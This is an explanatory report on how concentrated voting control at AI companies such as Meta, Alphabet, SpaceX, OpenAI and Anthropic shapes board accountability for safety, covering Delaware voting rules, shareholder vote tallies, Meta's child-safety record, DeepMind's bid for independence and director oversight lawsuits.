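# Concentrated voting control at AI companies and how their boards answer for safety

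## How votes decide who controls a board

Concentrated voting control means that one person, small group or body, called the controller, holds enough votes to choose a company's board of directors, whatever the other owners want. Several companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have some form of it. Founders hold shares with extra votes at Meta, at Alphabet (the parent of Google) and at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. A nonprofit has special rights to choose directors at OpenAI, and a trust has such rights at Anthropic. These arrangements matter for safety because the controller chooses the board, and the board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive who takes too much risk.

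In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. The chief executive and other managers make most of the decisions that affect safety, such as how long to test a model, whether to release it and when to halt a training run. Delaware law is the usual example because most large US companies incorporate there, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) note in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*. SpaceX comes under Texas law, which differs in places. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* provisions put a company's business under its board's direction. They also fully protect a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, and in practice much of what a board knows about a safety problem comes from the managers it supervises.

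Shareholders do not vote directly on safety decisions. They can bring a shareholder proposal, a resolution for the annual meeting that usually does not bind the board. They can also sue, often through a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. One ground for such a suit is a breach of the oversight duty, which requires directors to monitor the company's central risks and act on warnings. Otherwise, shareholders' influence rests on the threat of replacing directors, and the strength of that threat depends on their rights to elect and remove them.

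### The rights that make directors removable

The Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* subchapter requires an annual meeting to elect directors. If a company sets no date and 13 months pass without a meeting, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, to order one. Each share carries one vote unless the charter, the company's founding document, provides otherwise.

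Board elections use plurality voting by default, which means the candidates with the most votes win. Most board elections have only as many candidates as seats, so a nominee wins with a single vote in favour even if every other shareholder withholds support. Many large companies have therefore moved to majority voting, under which a nominee needs more votes for than against. A director who loses such a vote does not automatically leave, because Delaware directors hold office until they are replaced, resign or are removed. To address this, companies have directors sign a resignation in advance that takes effect if they miss the required vote, and the law allows this resignation to be irrevocable. Shareholders can also set the voting standard themselves in a bylaw, which the board may not later amend or repeal.

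A protest vote has limited effect without a rival candidate. Shareholders may nominate one, but most companies' bylaws require advance notice within a fixed period. Zeberkiewicz and Shaner (2020) point out that a board can shift this period by moving the meeting. Under most such bylaws, the deadline changes if the meeting is more than 30 days before or 70 days after the anniversary of the last one. Zeberkiewicz and Shaner advise great caution about changing an announced date during a proxy contest, in which a challenger and the board compete for the authority to vote shareholders' shares.

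Cumulative voting lets minority shareholders elect a director against the wishes of the majority. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder may cast them all for one candidate. On a board of nine, slightly more than a tenth of the votes then secures a seat, and public shareholders with 47% could elect four directors. Delaware permits cumulative voting only if the charter provides for it, and a founder who writes the charter has little reason to include it.

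Under Delaware's default rule, holders of a majority of the votes may remove any director, or the whole board, between elections, with or without cause. The courts have protected this right against attempts to narrow it. In the *Vaalco* case of 2015, the Court of Chancery struck down provisions that allowed removal only for cause at a company whose whole board stood for election every year, according to Richards Layton's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016). In *Frechter v. Zier*, it rejected a bylaw at the diet company Nutrisystem that required more than a simple majority to remove directors, according to National Law Review (2017). Only shareholders have this power, so directors cannot vote a colleague off the board even if they conclude that the colleague is reckless. The court reaffirmed this rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors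 of a Delaware Corporation*.

Removing a director is nonetheless harder than winning a contested election. Removal takes a majority of all the votes shareholders hold, including those of the many small shareholders who never vote, while a candidate needs only the most votes cast.

Usually only a third of a classified board stands for election each year, which makes its directors even harder to replace. Shareholders can remove them only for cause unless the charter is more lenient, and need two annual elections to replace a majority. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) notes that Delaware companies can leave up to 13 months between annual meetings, so a board can refuse a takeover bid and wait for the bidder to give up. A shareholder worried about safety faces the same delay. Misjudging a risk is also a weak ground for removal "for cause",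 which ordinarily means serious misconduct.

Whether shareholders can act before the next annual meeting depends on two further rights. The first is the right to call a special meeting, which is held between annual meetings to vote on a stated matter, such as removing directors. In Delaware, the board may call one, and so may anyone the charter or bylaws authorise, typically the chair or large shareholders, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*. Shareholders otherwise have no right to call one. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, lets holders of a set percentage of the votes demand a meeting. *Shareholder Voting* explains that a company cannot set that percentage above 25%.

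Written consent lets shareholders act by signed approvals, without a meeting. Delaware is more permissive here. Shareholders have this right unless the charter removes it, and they need only the number of votes that would pass the motion at a meeting where every share voted. The signatures must arrive within 60 days of the first one, and the other shareholders need only receive prompt notice afterwards. Foster (2019), in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that a board can more easily weaken the right to call a special meeting, because bylaws can restrict when, how and by whom a meeting is called, but a board cannot impose similar restrictions on written consent.

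In a company with many small owners, these rules determine how quickly a discontented majority can organise. A controller already holds a majority of the votes, so where the charter allows written consent, the controller can replace the entire board by signing a document. The other shareholders cannot remove a single director even if they all agree. Shareholders' rights over directors therefore make the board answerable to the controller.

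The Court of Chancery may remove a director without a vote, but only in narrow circumstances. The director must have been convicted or judged to have breached the duty of loyalty, and the court must find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. An honest misjudgment about safety would not qualify.

### Ten votes a share

A founder can hold half of a company's votes while owning less than half of the company. A dual-class company has at least two classes of shares with different voting power, and its supervoting shares carry more votes each than the ordinary shares sold to the public. Adams and Ferreira (2026) find in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that about 35% of US companies going public in 2025 had unequal voting rights, compared with roughly 10% in 2000.

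The usual ratio is ten to one. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all shares carries ten votes each and the remaining 1 − *p* carries one vote each. The first group has a majority once

10*p* > 1 − *p*, which gives 11*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%.

Holders of shares with ten votes each can outvote all the one-vote shares with 9.1% of the equity. With *k* votes per share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 50% for ordinary shares and under 5% for shares with twenty votes.

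The first group's share of all votes is 10*p*/(1 + 9*p*). Adams and Ferreira report that Elon Musk holds about 42% of SpaceX's cash-flow rights (the claim on the company's profits) and more than 80% of the votes. As a rough check, the formula gives 88% of the votes to a founder who owns 42% of the equity and all of the ten-vote shares. Other SpaceX insiders also hold ten-vote shares, which lowers Musk's share of the votes.

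Charters usually convert a supervoting share into an ordinary one when the holder sells it. The table shows what happens to a founder who starts with half the equity, all in ten-vote shares, and gradually sells.

| Founder's share of equity | Founder's share of votes | Gap (percentage points) | Votes relative to equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 | 1.8 times |
| 40% | 87.0% | 47.0 | 2.2 times |
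| 30% | 81.1% | 51.1 | 2.7 times |
| 20% | 71.4% | 51.4 | 3.6 times |
| 10% | 52.6% | 42.6 | 5.3 times |
| 5% | 34.5% | 29.5 | 6.9 times |

The founder can sell four-fifths of the original stake and still outvote everyone else. The percentage-point gap between the founder's share of the votes and share of the equity is widest when the founder owns about 24% of the company, and it narrows with further sales. The ratio of votes to equity, however, rises with every sale. The ratio is arguably more important than the gap, because it measures how little of the financial loss from a bad decision falls on the person who can impose it. A founder with 10% of the equity bears a tenth of any fall in the company's value but still picks the whole board.

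New share issues have a similar effect. Suppose a founder holds all 100 million of a company's ten-vote shares and the public holds 100 million one-vote shares. If the company issues another 300 million one-vote shares to raise money, the founder's ownership drops from 50% to 20%, but the founder's share of the votes drops only from 90.9% to 71.4%. The founder keeps a majority of the votes until the public holds a billion shares. If the company issues shares with no votes, it can raise any amount without reducing the founder's voting power.

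A shareholder can also gain control without buying any shares. Suppose two founders each own 10% of a company in ten-vote shares, and all other shares carry one vote. Each founder has 35.7% of the votes, so they control the company together but neither does alone. If one sells out and those shares convert to one-vote shares, the other's portion of the votes rises to 52.6%.

In practice, a shareholder can control a board without a majority of the votes. In a contested election, a holder of 40% of the votes loses only if more than two-thirds of the remaining votes go to the other side. To defeat a holder of one-third, the opposition needs more than half of the rest, which is still a lot given how many shareholders don't vote. Delaware's rules on conflicted transactions also recognize control without a majority. The Delaware Code defines a controlling stockholder for these rules as anyone with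 a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board. It also includes anyone who has at least a third of the votes and managerial authority over the business, if together these give power equivalent to a majority holder's.

Under Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange rules, a company is "controlled" if a single holder or group has more than 50% of the votes for directors. A controlled company must have an independent audit committee, but it does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for executive pay and board nominations. It can choose to meet the ordinary standards anyway, but this is less reassuring than it might be, because "independent" here refers to a director's ties to the company and its management. A director can pass that test while owing the seat entirely to the controller's votes. Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest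 are similarly relaxed. Nomination or election by an interested party does not, by itself, count as evidence that a director lacks independence from the transaction at issue.

### Changing what directors owe, or who elects them

The power to remove directors is separate from the duties directors owe while in office. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). In practice this leaves boards considerable room, because courts seldom second-guess business decisions and a board that delays a risky product can usually argue that an accident would cost stockholders more. The rule constrains a board that wants to give up profit for safety but cannot argue that doing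 so serves stockholders in the long term.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or about to be.

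The first ruling on how the balancing duty works came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that would raise their combined ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the independent directors who had approved the deal. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The court dismissed the case, holding that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh all three interests.

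The ruling also illustrates how little the form exposes directors to challenge. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The law firm WSGR expects this to give boards significant protection. There is a limit to what one can infer from the case, since the plaintiffs complained only about the price and never argued that the directors had neglected the company's public purpose. A claim of that kind would meet other obstacles, however:

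- Directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is meant to serve, so only shareholders can bring it.
- The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is a $10 billion holding.
- Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when the director has no conflict of interest.

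The company must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that benefit corporations lack strong mechanisms to keep profit from taking priority. Benefit corporation status also does not change the voting rules. It lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but whoever elected them can still replace them for doing so, or for failing to.

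A nonprofit has no shareholders, so who elects its board depends on whether it has voting members. If it does, Delaware's default rules give each member one vote, and the members elect the board. Any member can ask the Court of Chancery to order an overdue election. Members can also act by written consent unless the charter forbids it, and they can call a special meeting if the charter or bylaws give them that right. The board of a membership nonprofit therefore answers to its members much as a company's board answers to its investors.

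Many nonprofits have no such members, and their directors choose their own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn of a severe accountability problem because these boards face neither shareholder votes nor shareholder suits. State attorneys general supervise charities and can intervene, but they do not choose directors. If such a nonprofit controls a business, the business ultimately answers to directors whom nobody outside the board elected.

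### What insulation buys and what it costs

The best argument for concentrated control is that it allows a company to forgo profit. Directors who answer to dispersed investors may lose their seats if they hold back a lucrative product while competitors release theirs, whereas a controller can accept the lost profit. The same freedom protects projects that take many years to earn a return, which is how founders usually defend supervoting shares. Adams and Ferreira frame this as a matter of vision, because impatient shareholders sometimes deny a good idea the freedom it needs. The argument also applies to safety work at AI companies, which often produces nothing visible when it succeeds and is therefore an easy target for investors looking for savings.

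Some evidence suggests that insulation need not ruin a business. McDonnell and Rozenshtein review studies of companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark and mostly have self-perpetuating boards. These companies generally perform about as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat lower risk and more long-term stability. Evidence on their social performance is scarcer but fairly positive. These findings may not carry over to founders with supervoting shares, since a foundation has a stated purpose and no personal fortune to enlarge.

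Shielding a controller from shareholders improves safety only if the controller cares more about safety than the shareholders do. Voting rules give the controller the same freedom either way, so a founder who cares less about safety can press ahead with a risk that other owners would have refused.

The strongest objection is that nobody can correct a controller who is wrong, even one with good intentions. Adams and Ferreira observe that an arrangement that shields visionaries with sound judgment also shields those without it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders and has long opposed dual-class shares, argues in Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) that deference to a founder can, over time, entrench management and blind executives to the need for a change of strategy. Whether this happens in general is disputed, and Adams and Ferreira judge the evidence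 on dual-class companies' value inconclusive. But an average effect on share prices is a poor guide to the rare, severe error that matters most for safety.

The usual checks on a board are weak when one person or group controls the vote. Directors who object can lose their seats at the next vote. Public shareholders can sell their shares, but that doesn't change the board. Unless the charter contains a sunset, a clause that ends the special voting rights after a set time or event, those rights last until the controller gives them up or sells enough shares. The threat of damages is also a weak check, because Delaware law shields controlling stockholders, in that capacity, from paying for carelessness. They are liable for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law and improper personal gains, but not for a sincere, mistaken belief that a dangerous system is safe.

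## Shareholder votes at Meta and Alphabet

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can elect the whole board by himself. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin can do so if they vote together. The other shareholders still vote every year on directors and on proposals about AI, child safety and the voting structure. They cannot win a vote without the founders' support, but the vote counts show where they disagree with the founders.

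### The founders' shares

Before each annual meeting, companies send shareholders a proxy statement that includes the ballot and a list of the largest holders. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes on April 1, 2026. He owns about 13.5% of the company's shares. At Alphabet, Page and Brin together have 52.7% of the votes.

| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
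| One-vote shares (Class A) | 2.2 billion | about 5.8 billion |
| Ten-vote shares (Class B) | 342 million | 836 million |
| Shares with no vote (Class C) | none | about 5.4 billion |
| Founders' share of votes | 60.8% | 52.7% |
| Founders' share of equity | about 13.5% | about 11% |

The equity figure for Alphabet comes from PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, in which the investor network argues for equal votes. The founders cast 52.7% of Alphabet's votes with about 6% of its shares, all Class B. Most of the rest of their stake is in Class C shares.

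When Alphabet offered new Class A and Class C stock in 2026, the Class B shares were set to keep 58.83% of the votes, compared with 58.9% at the annual meeting. (Other insiders own the Class B shares that Page and Brin do not.)

Zuckerberg has more room to sell than the Alphabet founders do. He could sell about 111 million of his 342 million Class B shares, nearly a third, and still have a majority of the votes. Page and Brin have a majority only together. Assuming they own equal amounts, if one sold everything, the other would have about 35% of the votes, which might still be enough to win most shareholder votes.

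### Electing and removing directors

Meta's directors stand for election every year under plurality voting. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* set a stricter rule. A director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, and the board expects one who falls short to offer to resign. The rule makes little difference in practice because two people hold 52.7% of all the votes, which is always a majority of the votes present.

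Zuckerberg's votes also let him remove any director without giving a reason, because Meta does not have a classified board. Meta's charter allows him to do this by written consent, without a meeting, for as long as the Class B shares carry most of the votes. Alphabet does not allow written consent, so Page and Brin would have to remove a director at a meeting.

Meta has said in its annual reports that only its chair, its chief executive, its president or a majority of the board can call a special meeting. Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive.

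If Meta's Class B shares fell below half of the votes, the company would switch to a classified board with three-year terms, and only the directors could fill vacancies. The directors then in office would also decide which of them faced election first. If Zuckerberg sold enough shares to lose his majority, the board he had elected would therefore become harder to replace when the other shareholders gained a majority of the votes. He would also keep a veto over a takeover for some time, because the charter attached to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2021) gives Class B holders a separate vote on any change of control until their shares carry less than 35% of the votes. That would happen when they held about 5% of the equity.

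### Sale, departure and death

A Class B share at either company becomes an ordinary one-vote share when its owner sells it. Meta's charter makes an exception for certain "permitted transfers". It also lets the holders of a majority of Class B shares convert the whole class at once, so Zuckerberg could end the dual-class structure at any time.

A founder can control Meta or Alphabet without working there. Under Meta's charter, Class B shares convert automatically when they are transferred or when the Class B holders vote to convert them, but not when a holder resigns. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in 2019 and kept their votes and board seats.

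The two companies differ most in what happens to a founder's voting power when he dies. Facebook, as Meta was then called, warned investors in its 2012 prospectus that Zuckerberg's shares would pass to people or entities he had chosen. The new holders would have ten votes a share only if the transfer counted as permitted. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the lead independent director would become interim chair, but that position carries no shareholder votes. Google set a limit in its 2004 prospectus. A founder's Class B shares convert when he dies, except that Page and Brin may each leave voting control to the other for nine months.

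### How to read a tally

Companies report the votes for and against each proposal, but Meta does not separate Zuckerberg's votes from everyone else's. A reader can separate them with a short calculation. Suppose the controller casts a fraction *f* of all the votes, all of them against a proposal, and the proposal wins a share *s*. All of the support must come from the other shareholders, who cast the remaining 1 − *f*. Their level of support is therefore

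*s* / (1 − *f*).

One proposal in 2026 asked Meta to assess how it uses people's conversations with its AI chatbots to target advertising and content. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which gives the results of the May 27 meeting, records 327.5 million votes for it and 4,629.4 million against. Support was thus 6.6% of the votes cast. Zuckerberg holds 3,418.9 million votes, or 69.0% of those cast, which gives

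0.066 / (1 − 0.690) = 0.213.

About 21.3% of the other votes supported the proposal, and *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's count of the same meeting, gives the same figure. Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast (*f*) is 69.0%, higher than his 60.8% share of total voting power, because he votes all his shares and many other shareholders do not vote. Using 60.8% would put outside support at 16.9%.

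The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his votes against the proposal. Meta does not publish his ballot, but the votes in favour, the abstentions and the shares whose brokers had no instructions come to only about 552 million. Even if all of those were his, he would have cast at least 84% of his votes against.

At Alphabet, the answer depends more on who counts as the controller. A proposal for one vote per share won 31% at the meeting on June 5, 2026, where holders of 12.95 billion of the company's 14.18 billion votes were present. Page and Brin's 52.7% of the total is about 7.47 billion votes, or 57.7% of those present. If both founders voted against,

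0.31 / (1 − 0.577) = 0.73.

That is a low estimate, because some of the shares present came without instructions on this question and should not count as votes. If every Class B holder voted against, outside support rises to at least 87%. One published estimate is 96%, which implies that the excluded shares made up about 68% of the votes cast. Page and Brin hold less than that, so the estimate probably leaves out all the Class B shares. On any of these assumptions, most of the other shareholders wanted equal votes.

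### What shareholders asked for

The table applies the same method to the main proposals at Meta in 2026, again assuming that Zuckerberg opposed them all.

| Proposal at Meta, 2026 | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Move to one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
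| Report on the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess the use of data from AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Study linking executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

NorthStar, an asset manager, filed the proposal for one vote per share, asking the board to phase out the extra votes, ideally within seven years. In a separate letter to shareholders, NorthStar (2026) argued that the unequal voting rights had shielded management from accountability, citing two court verdicts against Meta in one week of March 2026.

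The board replied that the structure lets it focus on the long term and that independent directors protect the other shareholders. It also said various studies had found no harm to performance, although the research is less settled than that. The proponents calculated that 88% of outside votes had backed the same idea in 2025. An 85% vote a year later still does not oblige the board to act.

The Illinois state treasurer and a fund run by Schroders, an asset manager, asked Meta to publish vote results by share class, which would make the calculation above unnecessary. The board answered that shareholders already know how many Class B shares exist and who owns them, and that few companies with several share classes publish such figures. That is true, but a published count by class would show how often most of the other owners disagree with the board.

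The two AI proposals were about data. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, wanted an annual report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to build AI. Mercy Investment Services, which manages money for a Catholic order, led the proposal for a report on chatbot data. The board called both reports unnecessary. It cited Meta's existing privacy reviews and said the company does not use chatbot conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose advertisements.

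None of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta addressed how the company decides whether a new model is safe to release. Alphabet's ballot came closer, with a proposal on the board's oversight of AI and others on AI-generated misinformation and AI data, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026), a firm that tracks company boards. All ten of Alphabet's shareholder proposals failed.

Some proposals would have failed even without the founders' extra votes. Only three of the proposals at Meta won a majority of the outside vote, and all three concerned voting rights or executive pay. The 2026 proposals on AI and child safety would have lost even if Zuckerberg had not voted.

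Earlier proposals on child safety won far more support. Proponents of the 2026 proposal say the earlier ones received 53.8% of the votes outside management's control in 2023 and 59.1% in 2024. The 2024 proposal asked Meta to set targets and publish measurements showing whether its platforms were becoming safer for children. The 2026 proposal asked for a study of whether to tie executives' pay to child safety. Some investors who want better data may not want shareholders designing pay.

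The different request probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Support for a proposal on antisemitism and online hate also fell, from more than 46% of the outside vote in 2025 (by its supporters' count) to 21.3% in 2026. Shareholders seem to have become less willing to back proposals on social harms in general.

The 2024 child-safety proposal might have narrowly failed even with one vote per share. At 2026 turnout, Zuckerberg would have cast about 18% of the votes under that system, so a proposal he opposed would have needed about 61% of the other votes to pass. The child-safety proposal won slightly less than that. Its proponents would still have been a serious threat to the board, because they would have needed to persuade only a few more investors.

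### Votes against directors

Outside shareholders opposed some of Meta's directors more strongly than the overall results suggest. All twelve nominees won in 2026, and John Elkann, who had the least support, received 82.7% of the votes. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, which presumably went to every nominee, 55.4% of votes were withheld from Elkann.

| Meta director, 2026 | Role on the board | Votes withheld, without Zuckerberg's |
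|---|---|---|
| John Elkann | Pay and nominations committee | 55.4% |
| Peggy Alford | Chair of pay and nominations committee | 43.7% |
| Andrew Houston | Pay and nominations committee | 28.6% |
| Tony Xu | Pay and nominations committee | 28.3% |
| Dana White | Risk and strategy committee | 27.5% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chair and chief executive | 20.6% |
| Nancy Killefer | Chair of audit and privacy committee | 8.7% |

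At a company with majority voting and no controlling shareholder, Elkann would have fallen short of the required majority. With one vote per share, Zuckerberg's own stake would have brought his support to about 55%, enough to keep his seat.

The votes suggest that investors were protesting about governance and attendance. The four members of the committee that handles pay and board nominations all did badly, and Elkann and White were the two directors who attended less than 75% of their meetings in 2025. Killefer's committee oversees generative AI and the safety of young users, yet she kept the support of more than 90% of outside votes. Shareholders worried about safety either did not blame her or did not use her election to protest.

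All of Meta's directors except Zuckerberg count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, which do not require a controlled company to have an independent majority. But Alford was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, from 2017 to 2019. She now chairs the committee that evaluates his performance, and the board can nominate only people whom that committee has recommended. Several other directors run companies that buy advertising from Meta or sell it services. Meta discloses these commercial ties and says they do not interfere with the directors' judgment. None of this shows that a particular director has deferred to Zuckerberg.

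The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and privacy regulator, has had more effect on how Meta's board is organised than shareholders have. Its settlement with Meta sets independence and privacy requirements for the board's audit and privacy committee. The settlement concerns privacy, but the committee now also handles AI and child safety.

Page had the lowest support of the Alphabet directors whose previous election results appear in Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc (GOOGL) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). He received 80.9%, compared with 83.3% for the chair, John Hennessy, and 98.0% for Brin. If the founders cast about the same share of the votes then as in 2026, roughly 45% of the other votes went against Page. Page and Brin have similar voting power, so control alone cannot explain the 17-point gap in their support.

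### Child safety at Meta, from warning to settlement

Meta's record on child safety shows that other kinds of pressure can change a company when its shareholders cannot. Most outside votes supported a child safety proposal in both 2023 and 2024, an early warning from the company's owners. The board had recommended voting against both proposals, and Zuckerberg's votes defeated them.

In June 2025 Meta's board abolished a committee dedicated to privacy and product compliance. It gave that work, including generative AI and the well-being of young users, to the new audit and privacy committee, which also reviews the company's accounts. The board described this as a more effective structure. The new committee met five times in the rest of 2025, but the number of meetings doesn't measure how hard its members questioned management.

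Two months later, in August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes that conflicted with its policies, and removed them within weeks of Reuters asking about them.

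By the time of the 2026 proxy statement, child-safety campaigners had counted more than 1,800 lawsuits from children, parents, school districts and 42 state attorneys general. The plaintiffs claimed that Meta knew its products worsened young people's mental health and that adult strangers were continually contacting minors.

The board kept to its position, telling shareholders that Meta works aggressively against child exploitation and had introduced Teen Accounts, which have built-in protections for younger users. It also said that "progress on societal issues" was already one of four priorities it considered when setting executives' bonuses. Linking executive pay to child safety would not have affected Zuckerberg, who takes a salary of $1 a year and receives no bonus or new shares.

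In August 2026 Meta agreed to a child-safety settlement worth up to $18 billion, according to press reports. The full amount is more than a fifth of Meta's 2025 operating income of $83.3 billion. Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of the shares, so he would indirectly bear about $2.4 billion of it, before any tax relief or insurance. The other shareholders would bear about $15.6 billion, although they could not have removed any director over the conduct that led to the settlement.

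The money came from legal claims by people outside the company, which a controlling shareholder cannot vote down. Shareholders may have had some influence in private. Meta met with more than 50 of them between its 2025 and 2026 shareholder meetings, and youth safety was among the main topics. But the visible changes followed press exposure and legal claims, and settlements come after the harm has happened. Shareholders also sued Meta's directors over earlier privacy failures, in a case about the directors' duty of oversight.

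### When a controller chooses caution

Zuckerberg can also use his control in favour of safety. In September 2026, he said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was speaking after Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, and he used the delay to suggest that companies could be careful without an industry-wide slowdown.

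Defenders of concentrated control say it gives companies the freedom to forgo profit, and the Muse delay is an example. The example is limited because the account comes from Zuckerberg himself, who gave it while arguing against an industry-wide slowdown.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, spent years trying to prevent any one company's owners from controlling certain decisions about AI. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, the founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) that DeepMind built. Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not judge its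 independence.

DeepMind's leaders then sought legal independence for the laboratory. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that one idea was a structure used by nonprofits, because the founders believed a single company should not control such powerful technology. Later press accounts describe a plan to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has no shareholders. Alphabet would have continued to fund DeepMind in return for an exclusive licence to its technology, provided Alphabet did not use the technology for weapons or surveillance.

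The separation plan would have given Alphabet most of the commercial benefit of owning DeepMind but taken away its power to choose who ran the laboratory. Alphabet already owned DeepMind outright and paid its bills, so it had little to gain by agreeing. DeepMind's leaders could threaten to resign, but they had no votes to force a separation.

Google ended the talks, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff in April 2021. According to Olson, he also said an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Those executives ultimately answered to Alphabet's board, and so to Page and Brin.

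## Suing directors over safety at Boeing and Meta

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controller can still sue the directors through a derivative suit. Even a pension fund with a tiny stake can bring one against a board that Mark Zuckerberg elected. Winning is much harder, because Delaware courts hold directors liable for poor oversight only if the directors acted in bad faith. The courts dismiss most of these claims before the shareholders can question a witness. Suits against the directors of Boeing and Meta got past that stage, and both ended in settlements that the directors' insurers paid.

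### What the oversight duty requires

The oversight duty gets its common name from Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over accusations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches the board. He also thought a claim that directors had failed in this duty might be the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

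The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can breach it in two ways:

- **No system:** they make no real attempt to set up a way for the company's central risks to be reported to them.
- **Ignored warnings:** they have such a system but consciously disregard what it tells them.

Either way, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. This is partly because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith, and most large companies have adopted such a clause. A director who reads the safety reports and draws the wrong conclusion has been careless at worst, but one who never asks for a report on the company's most dangerous product may have acted in bad faith.

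Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because a derivative claim belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. To bypass the board, shareholders must show that at least half the directors cannot judge the matter fairly, usually because they could be held liable themselves or depend on someone who could. Delaware's current test comes from a 2021 ruling against a shareholder who had brought a separate suit against Zuckerberg over a plan to issue non-voting shares. Shareholders have to meet the test with specific facts about each director before the lawsuit gives them any right to documents or testimony, and most oversight claims fail at this point.

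A suit against an ice cream maker showed how a safety claim against directors could survive. A listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries in early 2015 killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

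Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was critical to its survival. Yet the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board's minutes gave no sign that directors had heard about them. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and undergone inspections, but the court was not persuaded because neither showed that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

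The standard for directors is still low. The law firm Jones Day argued in *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight* (2019) that the ruling was not a major change, since directors need only make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable oversight system. A board that tries to do this but does it badly will usually escape liability.

For a company that mainly sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a court could easily treat model safety the way it treated food safety at Blue Bell. That argument is harder to make about Meta and Alphabet, which earn most of their money from advertising. Meta's audit and privacy committee also handles generative AI, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that the board had no oversight system at all.

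### Building a case from company records

Before they sue, shareholders gather facts by inspecting the company's records. Delaware law allows this for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The shareholder needs only a "credible basis" for the suspicion, a much lower standard than proof.

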